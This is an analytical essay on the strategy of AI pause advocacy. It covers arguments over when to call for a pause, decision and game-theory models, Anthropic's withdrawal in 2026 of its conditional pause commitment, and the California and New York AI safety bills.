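Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. She pointed out that nobody can choose exactly when AI stops, because a pause takes time to arrange and AI keeps improving in the meantime. It is also hard to tell how dangerous the newest models are, so people who wait until they are sure of the danger will start very late. She disputed the idea of "pausing credit", a limited willingness to pause that is used up after a few months.

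1. A major obstacle to support for a pause is the belief that a pause is impossible.
2. A pause that happened would disprove this belief and leave behind the machinery for pausing. It would also show members of the public, many of whom dislike AI but feel powerless, that institutions can control it.
3. So a pause now would make another pause later much more likely.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, added reasons to doubt Shulman's expectation that acting will become easier. AI that can do most jobs will be worth so much money that companies will lobby hard to keep developing it. If such a system also lets one person in a garage do the work of a research team, inspectors will find it harder to catch secret projects. But Dickens admits that people who lose their jobs to AI may demand a halt, and that this could outweigh the money. He adds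 that even a campaign started now may take so long that the earliest achievable pause comes at human-level AI anyway. If so, the two camps could want a pause at about the same time and still disagree about when to start asking for it.

Holly Elmore, who co-founded the campaign group PauseAI and runs its American organisation, thinks campaigners must start now, whenever they want a pause to begin. She argues that nobody can reliably time a political request, that an option becomes more popular as people get used to it, and that advocates who call a moratorium unrealistic help make it so. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said the institute would never have published its 2023 letter if it had listened to the AI safety community. She thought not publishing it would have been a huge mistake,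 because polls soon showed the public was ready to hear the message.

Those polls fit her view that insiders had underestimated the public, but without earlier polls for comparison, they aren't evidence that familiarity increased support. Familiarity can also reduce support for a proposal if people mostly hear criticism of it. Elmore also thinks campaigners need only state the outcome they want and can leave the policy details open. This makes a call easier to issue, but if the call fails, later legislators have less to work with.

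Elmore and Shulman disagree less than they appear to. Shulman told her that the full request should be an agreement between states, and Elmore said that PauseAI's proposed pause is international. However, PauseAI also urged individual countries on its website to act right away, and Elmore personally thinks that a pause by the United States alone would slow its rivals, because they copy American research. Shulman accepts that this is partly true but expects the rivals to close the gap anyway. He warned advocates against intermediate goals that make things much worse if the global agreement never comes.

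Leahy and Gabe's argument is about candour rather than timing. One example they give is people who privately want a halt but publicly praise milder policies, which companies can then present as the sensible middle. They call this concealment lying and hope to reverse it in stages. Well-known safety organisations would first say publicly that AGI progress should stop, then safety staff inside the companies would repeat it, and then the company leaders who agree would say so too. This is a cascade of the kind Granovetter described, and it could begin even if every government and company refused the request. But candour does not settle which policy to campaign for. Karnofsky said openly in his essay that he would pause if it were up to him, and he still chose to work on something else.

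### Whether one pause makes the next easier

Several replies to Grace tested her third step against the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments took emergency measures in 2020, but one commenter doubted that this had left them better prepared to do so again. Before the pandemic, most people presumably accepted that such measures might be necessary. Afterwards, more of them seemed to think badly of the measures, and opponents had spent years organising. The commenter concluded that doing something once helps only if people come to regard it as effective and fair.

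Other commenters answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas a halt to AI research would barely affect most people. Another suggested that a future government could copy Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that financed fast vaccine production. Both sides may be right, because the pandemic probably improved governments' systems for responding to emergencies while making the public less willing to accept restrictions. Nobody in the exchange had data on either effect. But a refused call to pause AI creates no such systems and imposes no restrictions, so the Covid comparison has little to do with what happens after a failed call.

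One person who replied was "basically 50-50" on whether an early pause makes a later one more or less likely. The commenter worried about pausing while the immediate risk was low. China might catch up if the United States stopped alone, and powerful companies could say, probably correctly, that the pause had done little for safety. Davidson is also torn. He accepts that pausing today might make a future pause more likely, but fears the opposite if people see no benefit.

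People also disagreed about how long a pause takes to arrange. Several noted that the US government had recently restricted the release of new AI models at short notice. One thought officials could get most of the way to a domestic halt by telling the large companies to stop and working out the details later. Another commenter expected an international pause to take years, with a failed round of negotiations, a second round, and then an agreement that takes effect two years after it is signed. The first view favours waiting, but only for a national pause and only if the danger becomes obvious in time. Restricting a model's release is also much easier than stopping the research behind it.

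A different objection was that "pausing credit" has two meanings. One is the lead that lets a company or country pause alone, which is finite and shrinks by a month for each month of pausing. The commenter who made this point knew of nobody who thought an international pause was possible but could last only a few months. The other meaning is political willingness to pause, which might shrink or grow when people draw on it. The metaphor seems to get most of its force from the first meaning.

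### What is left if the answer is no

Most of Shulman's case for saving a pause concerns the effects of an actual pause, such as using up a lead, giving influence to reckless companies, and letting chips and algorithms accumulate during a ban. Those arguments do not apply to a call that is refused. Karnofsky's case applies only when the campaign gets a weak substitute. Shulman's point about political capital still applies, because advocates spend it when they ask, whatever the answer.

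Grace's argument changes even more when a call fails. She says a successful pause would disprove the belief that a pause is impossible. If that belief is a major obstacle, a well-publicised refusal probably strengthens it, so her first premise then supports the infeasibility view. Failure weakens the arguments of Elmore and of Leahy and Gabe less, because the benefits they describe come from people hearing the demand and finding out who agrees with it.

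The philosopher Nick Bostrom included refused calls in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a push for one, could backfire. Most need a pause or at least some regulation to happen, such as an exemption that moves AI work into the military or a brief moratorium that becomes permanent. Four can follow from a call that nobody heeds:

- No catastrophe occurs, and people take later warnings less seriously.
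- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance, and countries compete harder.
- Agitation makes some people extreme or violent, and attitudes to AI become so polarised that institutions can no longer pass careful safety policy.
- Supporters of AI organise against the campaign, and leading companies play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

Bostrom calls the dangers on his list "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. He also says a failed call might help by bringing more money for safety research, as an acceptable alternative to pausing, and by prompting the world to prepare more seriously. A critic of the list replied that pause campaigners could not be to blame because companies were already playing down risk and sidelining researchers. That does not follow, because a campaign can make an existing trend worse. But since the trend was already under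 way, hostility after a failed call is weak evidence that the call caused it.

Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, made the most detailed case that a failed push does lasting damage. He wrote it in March 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht argues that the pause movement has no moderates in Congress who share its goals, and so cannot benefit from the favourable radical flank effect that campaigners often hope for, in which a movement's more extreme wing makes its moderates look reasonable. Within hours of the bill's introduction, moderate Democrats had called it "idiocy" and "China First". He expects other legislators to condemn the pause because that is an easy way to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology. If moderates do borrow something from the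 movement, he thinks they will take the popular worry about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

Leicht identifies an effect the general theory leaves out, that people can find a demand useful to oppose. But his evidence is the first few days of reaction to one bill, and two of the most hostile senators may not represent the rest. He also concedes that people can always look for a middle ground between a good policy and a worse one. To judge his prediction, we would need to know what moderate legislators proposed a year or two later, and whether they used the pause proposal as an excuse to do less or as a reason to do something.

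### A model of the choice

A small calculation shows how much depends on what failure does. Let p be the chance that an early call succeeds, and q the chance that a later call succeeds if nobody makes the early one. Let d be the change in q that an early failure causes, which can be positive or negative. V1 and V2 are the values of an early and a later pause. Suppose first that an early success uses up the later chance, as Shulman feared. Asking now is then better when

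p·V1 + (1 − p)(q + d)·V2 > q·V2,

which is the same as

d > p(q − V1/V2) / (1 − p).

For illustration, suppose p = 0.05, q = 0.2, V1 = 0.3 and V2 = 1. The break-even value of d is about −0.005, so asking now is better than waiting unless failure lowers the later chance from 20 per cent to below about 19.5 per cent. If failure lowers it to 15 per cent, asking now is worth 0.158, compared with 0.2 for waiting. If failure raises it to 25 per cent, asking now is worth 0.253. Changing the other assumptions affects the result much less.

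| Assumption about an early success | Break-even d | Later chance needed after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 0.3, uses up the later chance | −0.005 | 19.5% |
| Worth 0.1 (Davidson's factor of ten), uses up the later chance | +0.005 | 20.5% |
| Does harm (−0.3), as a bad partial pause might, and uses up the later chance | +0.026 | 22.6% |
| Worth 0.3, leaves the later chance at 20% | −0.016 | 18.4% |
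| Worth 0.3, raises the later chance to 40%, as Grace might expect | −0.026 | 17.4% |

The first two rows show a weakness in the argument for waiting. Even if a later pause is worth three times as much as an early one, a one-in-five chance of getting it is a poor reason to wait. Success now is the worse outcome only if V1 is less than q times V2, which with those odds means an early pause must be worth less than a fifth of a later one. Davidson's figure meets that condition, and Shulman gave no figure.

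In the last row, an early success adds to the later chance instead of using it up. If s is the amount it adds, asking now is better when d exceeds −p(V1/V2 + s) / (1 − p). Grace's optimism about success therefore allows failure to do only a little more harm before asking becomes a mistake, because success is so unlikely. At p = 0.3, the same assumptions would justify asking now even if failure destroyed the later chance completely, but few people who have called for a pause thought their odds were that good.

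The change d must be one that the failure causes. People may also learn from a refusal that the later chance was always lower than they thought, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule, but that chance would have been just as low if the advocates had kept quiet. People who wait can still draft laws, or ask for a pause that begins on a fixed date or when a stated danger sign appears. One commenter on a similar argument suggested that a company could create a natural date by promising to stop on it if a named rival did too. Another thought an announced date would encourage companies to rush beforehand.

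Nobody knows d to within five percentage points, let alone half of one, so advocates on both sides have little reason to be confident. The most useful evidence is how earlier refusals affected later efforts.

### When a state would want a moratorium

The chance of a later pause also depends on whether governments would see a halt as good for their own countries. Many critics think they never could, because each country would gain by continuing while others stopped. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a halt could be in each country's interest. Most of the seven are philosophers, and two also work with the Future of Life Institute.

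The paper models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of size C, which can be larger than 1. A winner that paused always keeps control, while a winner that raced keeps control with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. The size of that boost is B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. The larger σ is, the less ability and speed affect the result.

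Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)]·(1 − e^(−B))·R − 1.

It should pause even against a rival that races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)]·(e^B − 1)·R − 1.

The two conditions produce four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. In their first example, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the formulas give these ranges for C.

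| World | Stable result | Equal rivals | Leader wins 90% on equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A government that thought losing control meant extinction would presumably set C far above 1.6. So if both governments believed in a 15 per cent risk, equal rivals would not be bound to race, and their main difficulty would often be trusting each other. This corrects the claim that a moratorium can never serve a state's interest, but it depends on both governments believing in the risk, and on each being able to tell whether the other has stopped, which the model does not cover.

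Roussel and colleagues then argue that perceptions of C are rising, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the 2023 letter, the extinction statement two months later and several opinion polls, followed by Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the new government safety institutes. If they are right, a series of refused calls can be a sign that a pause is becoming more feasible.

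The evidence does not establish that. A statement shows that its signatories are willing to express a view in public, but many of them already held that view, and their signatures are weak evidence of what presidents and generals believe. The polls asked different questions on different dates, so they cannot show a trend. A tally of public statements can only go up, and the paper counts calls but not refusals. It includes President Biden's order but omits President Trump's revocation of it, which came sixteen months before the paper appeared.

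C measures how bad a loss of control would be, but most of the statements and polls are about how worried people are, which also depends on how likely they think it is. In the model, likelihood enters through s, and greater danger has mixed effects because the model assumes that a riskier race is also a faster one. For equal rivals, raising the risk of racing from 5 to 15 per cent makes a state more willing to pause alongside its rival (the first threshold falls from about 2.9 to 1.6) but less willing to pause alone (the second rises from about 5.2 to 8.9).

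Roussel and colleagues also hold the other variables fixed, but a public call could change those too. Bostrom worries that a campaign advertises AI's strategic importance, which in their model means that W might rise. For equal rivals, raising W from 0.7 to 1 moves the first threshold from about 0.8 to 1.6, so leaders would have to think a catastrophe twice as bad to offset the change. If a call makes leaders more afraid of both losing control and losing the race, it could help or hinder a pause overall.

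In the Trust world, each government needs a reason to expect the other to stop, so a call's effect on that expectation matters as much as how frightening the call is. A letter by American scientists gives Beijing little reason to expect Washington to stop, and if Washington rejects the letter, Beijing has a reason to expect that it won't. A failed call would build more confidence if people whom both governments trusted had signed it, or if it produced a way to check compliance that officials could use in the next negotiations.

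## Company promises to pause, and their withdrawal

Many people who wanted restraint in 2023 thought a public call for an immediate pause was hopeless, so they instead asked AI companies to promise to pause only if their models became dangerous before they had the safeguards to handle them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first major company to make such a promise, and it withdrew the promise in February 2026. If these promises had led to a pause, it would be reasonable to blame the failure of the 2023 letter on asking for too much, too publicly.

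### How the policies worked

The promises came in documents called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR wanted each developer to state which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, how it would test for them, and whether it was prepared to pause if it found them. For example, a future model might be able to guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Before releasing the model, its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help. If the developer could not also protect the model from theft, it would have to stop developing similar models until it could.

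Anthropic (2023) turned this into a system of AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

1. Test for signs of the next level every three months, and whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) has grown fourfold.
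2. If a model shows the signs and the next level's safeguards are ready, switch them on and continue.
3. If the safeguards are not ready, pause training and check whether the test was too cautious.
4. If the danger is real, stay paused until the company has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.

Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger when a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. It tested at every fourfold increase, so a model should not have been able to go from safe to dangerous between two tests. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

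METR suggested an escape clause for developers whose rivals would not stop. A developer that had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, could continue if it told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic described a narrower exception. It could imagine loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It also wrote that dangers in other companies' language models would not make the same dangers acceptable in its own.

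### The middle ground and its critics

In its original announcement, ARC Evals called responsible scaling policies "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that stopped development if dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise let it continue. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger went further, presenting the policies as a concrete form of what pause campaigners wanted. He said he was happy that people were making strong demands and hoped to focus them on something more specific. Paul Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind the policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good safety standards, together with strong evidence of danger, would make a pause much more feasible, though he did not know whether it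 would be feasible even then.

Leahy and Gabe objected that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They said ARC Evals' phrase did much the same. People then repeatedly told Leahy and Gabe that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling.

Their account of these conversations is the only evidence of how listeners reacted, but the framing is documented. Amodei said on a podcast in October 2023 that the "extreme position" of simply stopping made little sense to him. Later that month, METR replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal" and added that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. It said in a footnote that readers had worried people would think it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an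 immediate, reliable global one. So METR took the objection seriously, though nobody measured whether the original wording had reduced support for the pause campaign.

### What Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic kept the central promise of its policy through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company gave up that promise in version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

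| Situation | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Pause training until they are | Publish an assessment of the risks and say whether the benefits justify them; delay only in certain cases |
| Rivals' models are also dangerous | No reason to accept the same danger | Can count in favour of continuing, but if it is a major reason, the board and an oversight trust must approve |
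| Safeguards for the most capable models | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry and sets itself more modest public goals |

Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two cases, both involving AI that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lasts only as long as the lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it must match their safety. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause at other times.

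Anthropic had promised to stop if it saw a danger sign, whatever other companies did. Now, unless it is well ahead, it promises to stop only if all its leading rivals are already careful. In Granovetter's model, its threshold, the share of others that must act first, rose from zero to nearly all. Anthropic withdrew the original promise before keeping it would have been expensive. The policy's documents record no halt under the old rules, and when Anthropic could no longer rule out level 3 in May 2025, it had the safeguards ready and switched them on.

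### The reasons it gave

Anthropic (2026) cited competitors, the political climate and the lack of regulation in explaining its decision. It also said its tests were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which governments put competitiveness and growth first. It added that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

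The policy itself puts more weight on competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

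Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gave a different main reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the change was mainly a response to design flaws in the policy. People understood the higher safety levels to require protection from state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve that within two years except by pausing, possibly for years. He wrote that staff knew that declaring a model to have crossed the threshold would badly damage the company for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable decision.

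In 2023, a commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay suggested that Amazon's promised investment would create similar pressure, tempting Anthropic to say its models had not reached level 3. That prediction was wrong, since Anthropic applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. The pressure Karnofsky describes came at the next levels, where compliance meant stopping. He has a financial interest in Anthropic and a reason to defend his own work, but this admission doesn't help the company, which makes it easier to believe.

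Anthropic's experience also suggests that if advocates wait until the evidence is clear, as Shulman argues they should, they may wait longer than they expect. Karnofsky now expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone then, people would mostly see it as crying wolf, and rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Anthropic reported that governments were not automatically acting as AI became more capable. These are one company's observations up to early 2026, and Karnofsky is guessing how people would react to a pause.

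### What the withdrawn promise cost

METR had hoped a scaling policy would be a strong, reliable signal of how a developer would behave. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally, but was surprised how few people could say exactly who had promised what. Zvi devoted a post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to how far the company had broken its word, and campaigners criticized the company for the decision in a public statement that November.

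Anyone who negotiates a conditional pause in future will know that a company can rewrite its own promise, and will probably want a law or an outside enforcer. A refused call does not damage trust in this way. The signatories of the 2023 letter did not get the pause they asked for, but nobody had relied on them to deliver it.

Karnofsky thought it would have been worse to keep the promise until the last moment and then drop it. He didn't believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. OpenAI did halt training later in 2026, but each halt lasted no more than about two weeks. Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude from the change that companies' statements about safety could not be relied on, or that regulators could not leave safety to companies. He considered both conclusions mostly true.

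### Would direct advocacy have done better?

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a critic argued that the AI safety community had made the wrong choice three years earlier. The critic and others had wanted to persuade governments to slow AI directly, for example by limiting the computing power used in training. Others preferred to develop tests and get companies to commit to acting on the results. By the critic's estimate, about 60 per cent of the community's talent and funding went into the second plan, and little regulation of that kind followed.

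Karnofsky agreed that conditional commitments would not trigger a pause in this environment. But he said advocacy for an immediate pause would not trigger one either, and he thought there had never been a promising path to one. Political support for slowing AI had been much weaker than he had hoped, and he thought this counted even more heavily against "pause now" movements. He had seen governments require reports on large training runs, but had seen almost no interest in limiting their size.

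He also argued that the testing framework had changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic built filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and he believed they would have been less robust without something like the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Governments then began to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the company frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

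This is good evidence that the framework had influence, but not that it brought a pause closer. Karnofsky himself wrote that no government had come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions. One commenter pointed to a measure in the European code under which developers proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. That resembles a conditional pause, but developers judge the risks using their own frameworks. Another participant, who had defended the policies in 2023, said that their success had depended on regulation adopting them, and that this now looked extremely unlikely.

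The critic described the progress of direct advocacy as "not great, but also not terrible", about what the critic had expected in 2023, since support takes years to build. Nobody can observe what advocacy would have achieved with the money and people that went into testing and company commitments, and the participants disagreed about the size of that effort. Some thought 60 per cent was too high. The critic first suggested that the policy had driven most safety work at Anthropic, then reduced the estimate to between 15 and 20 per cent.

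They also disagreed about what to compare. Karnofsky objected to comparing all direct regulation with the narrow goal of getting companies to adopt scaling policies. When he compared specific goals, he thought explicit attempts to slow AI had made no progress, while advocates of scaling policies had helped bring about some laws. That is a fair reading of the results so far. But if campaigners for an immediate pause had much less support, their failure is weak evidence about whether a well-funded campaign could succeed.

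### What both failures have in common

Companies gave similar reasons for refusing the public request to pause and for withdrawing the private promise. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute thought laboratories would like to pause but could not do so alone. In 2026 Anthropic said much the same about itself, although it had written its own conditions for pausing and had more than two years to prepare. The similarity makes it less likely that the 2023 letter failed because its organisers asked publicly or demanded too much.

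How much less likely depends on whether the scaling policies were a serious attempt to get a pause. Suppose an observer at first thinks it equally likely that the public calls failed because the campaigners asked in the wrong way or because competition and politics would have defeated any request. Suppose also that the moderate route had a 50 per cent chance of failing under the first explanation and 95 per cent under the second. Its failure then raises the probability of the second explanation from 50 to about 66 per cent.

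Karnofsky says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies. An observer might therefore have given them a 90 per cent chance of not producing one if a pause was within reach, and a 95 per cent chance if it was not. In that case, their failure to produce one should raise the observer's belief that a pause is out of reach only from 50 to about 51 per cent. But Karnofsky also hoped in 2023, in *We're Not Ready*, that broad agreement on conditional pausing would lead to well-enforced regulation, and by February 2026 it had not. The comparison is therefore some evidence, though weaker than if the policies' supporters had aimed for a voluntary pause. The two efforts also competed for the same people and money, and if Leahy and Gabe are right, supporters of the policies made the public campaign harder.

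If competition and politics defeated both efforts, campaigners deserve less blame for asking openly, but a pause also looks harder to achieve by any route while those conditions last. Karnofsky wants Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations to be ready for governments to enforce if there is ever "a surge in political will". Kingdon advised advocates to prepare in this way while they wait for a policy window. A commenter under Karnofsky's post thought Anthropic should help create that political will, and wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

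## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the laws after it

In 2024, California's legislature tried to turn something like the AI companies' voluntary promises into law. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill, in February. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed a weaker bill by Wiener. The effects of this failure are easier to trace than those of the 2023 letter because legislatures publish their drafts.

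### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training one, a developer would have needed to protect it against theft, publish a safety protocol that included the conditions for a shutdown, and be able to shut everything down promptly, including the training run and every copy the developer controlled.

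The developer then had to test the model. It could not release the model, or use it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The bill set legal conditions on training and releasing AI models but did not call for a general pause on either. A company that took the required precautions could train a model of any size, and would be the first to judge whether the model was safe. Independent auditors would check its compliance every year, and the state attorney general could ask a court to intervene.

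Its opponents still fought it as a restraint on development. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. In April, it had objected to possible criminal liability, orders to delete models and reporting rules that it thought open-source developers could not follow. An analysis for the California State Assembly also lists the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress as opponents. Three outside groups promoted the bill as its official sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it.

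Wiener had already weakened the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, before it reached the governor. Tech Policy Press reports that in August he removed criminal penalties for perjury, dropped a planned regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. It then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

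### The veto and what Newsom signed instead

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said the state might well have to act without Congress.

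Newsom's objection about size fits poorly with his later decision to sign the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). That bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The two bills differ much more in what they require than in whom they cover, so the burden on companies, or their opposition to it, probably mattered more than his veto message suggests.

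On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had recruited a working group of experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and one of the group's three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Even so, the group's final report, in June 2025, described growing evidence of severe risks and recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In July, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that he was adding rules based on the report to SB 53, a bill already before the legislature (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

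SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The leading companies already had such frameworks in their responsible scaling policies, as the legislature noted in the law. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the law did not prevent Anthropic in February 2026 from withdrawing its promise to pause.

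New York lawmakers first tried for a law much closer to SB 1047. Six months after Newsom's veto, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which included yearly audits, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and penalties based on training costs. Legislators removed the audits but kept the release ban in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which passed the Senate almost unanimously in June.

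Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly all of New York's bill with California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from the California text and keep a few stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the agreed replacement in March 2026. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027.

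| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE, as passed June 2025 | RAISE, as amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Transparency | Publish safety protocol | Publish framework and a report on each new model | Publish safety protocol | As SB 53, plus a filing with the state |
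| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for damages | State could sue for damages, including punitive ones | No new liability | No private lawsuits | No private lawsuits |

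SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53 kept more of SB 1047's transparency rules than of its other provisions, and in some respects expanded them. For example, it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

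### How much the defeat contributed

The evidence that a failed effort helps later ones is stronger here than for the 2023 letter, partly because it does not come only from the losing side. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for legislators, traces the new bill back to SB 1047, through the veto and the working group. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had much less reason to ask experts for an alternative in autumn 2024.

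Many of the same people stayed involved. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who had written the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worked on SB 53 at Encode. The official analysis lists 48 supporters of SB 53, including labour unions, the California Democratic Party and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter.

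Some of SB 1047's wording also survived the veto. SB 53 kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and much of the procedure for anonymous complaints by staff. Under SB 1047, the 72 hours for reporting an incident could start when a developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. New York's final law uses the same words.

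The sponsors disagreed about what the veto meant. On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. But Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) said the veto "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity" for guardrails on AI. That was too pessimistic about whether any law would pass, but it was about right for the next two years if "guardrails" meant audits and a ban on dangerous releases.

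The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047, but Wiener had not yet added the transparency rules, so that vote doesn't measure support for them. The Assembly passed the expanded bill in September by 45 to 7. That was slightly fewer votes in favor than the 48 for SB 1047, but less than half as many against.

### Do second attempts usually do better?

Comparing bills that legislators reintroduce after a defeat with bills they introduce for the first time would be a biased test of the groundwork view. Sponsors tend to give up on hopeless bills, so the reintroduced ones would pass more often even if defeat did nothing to help them.

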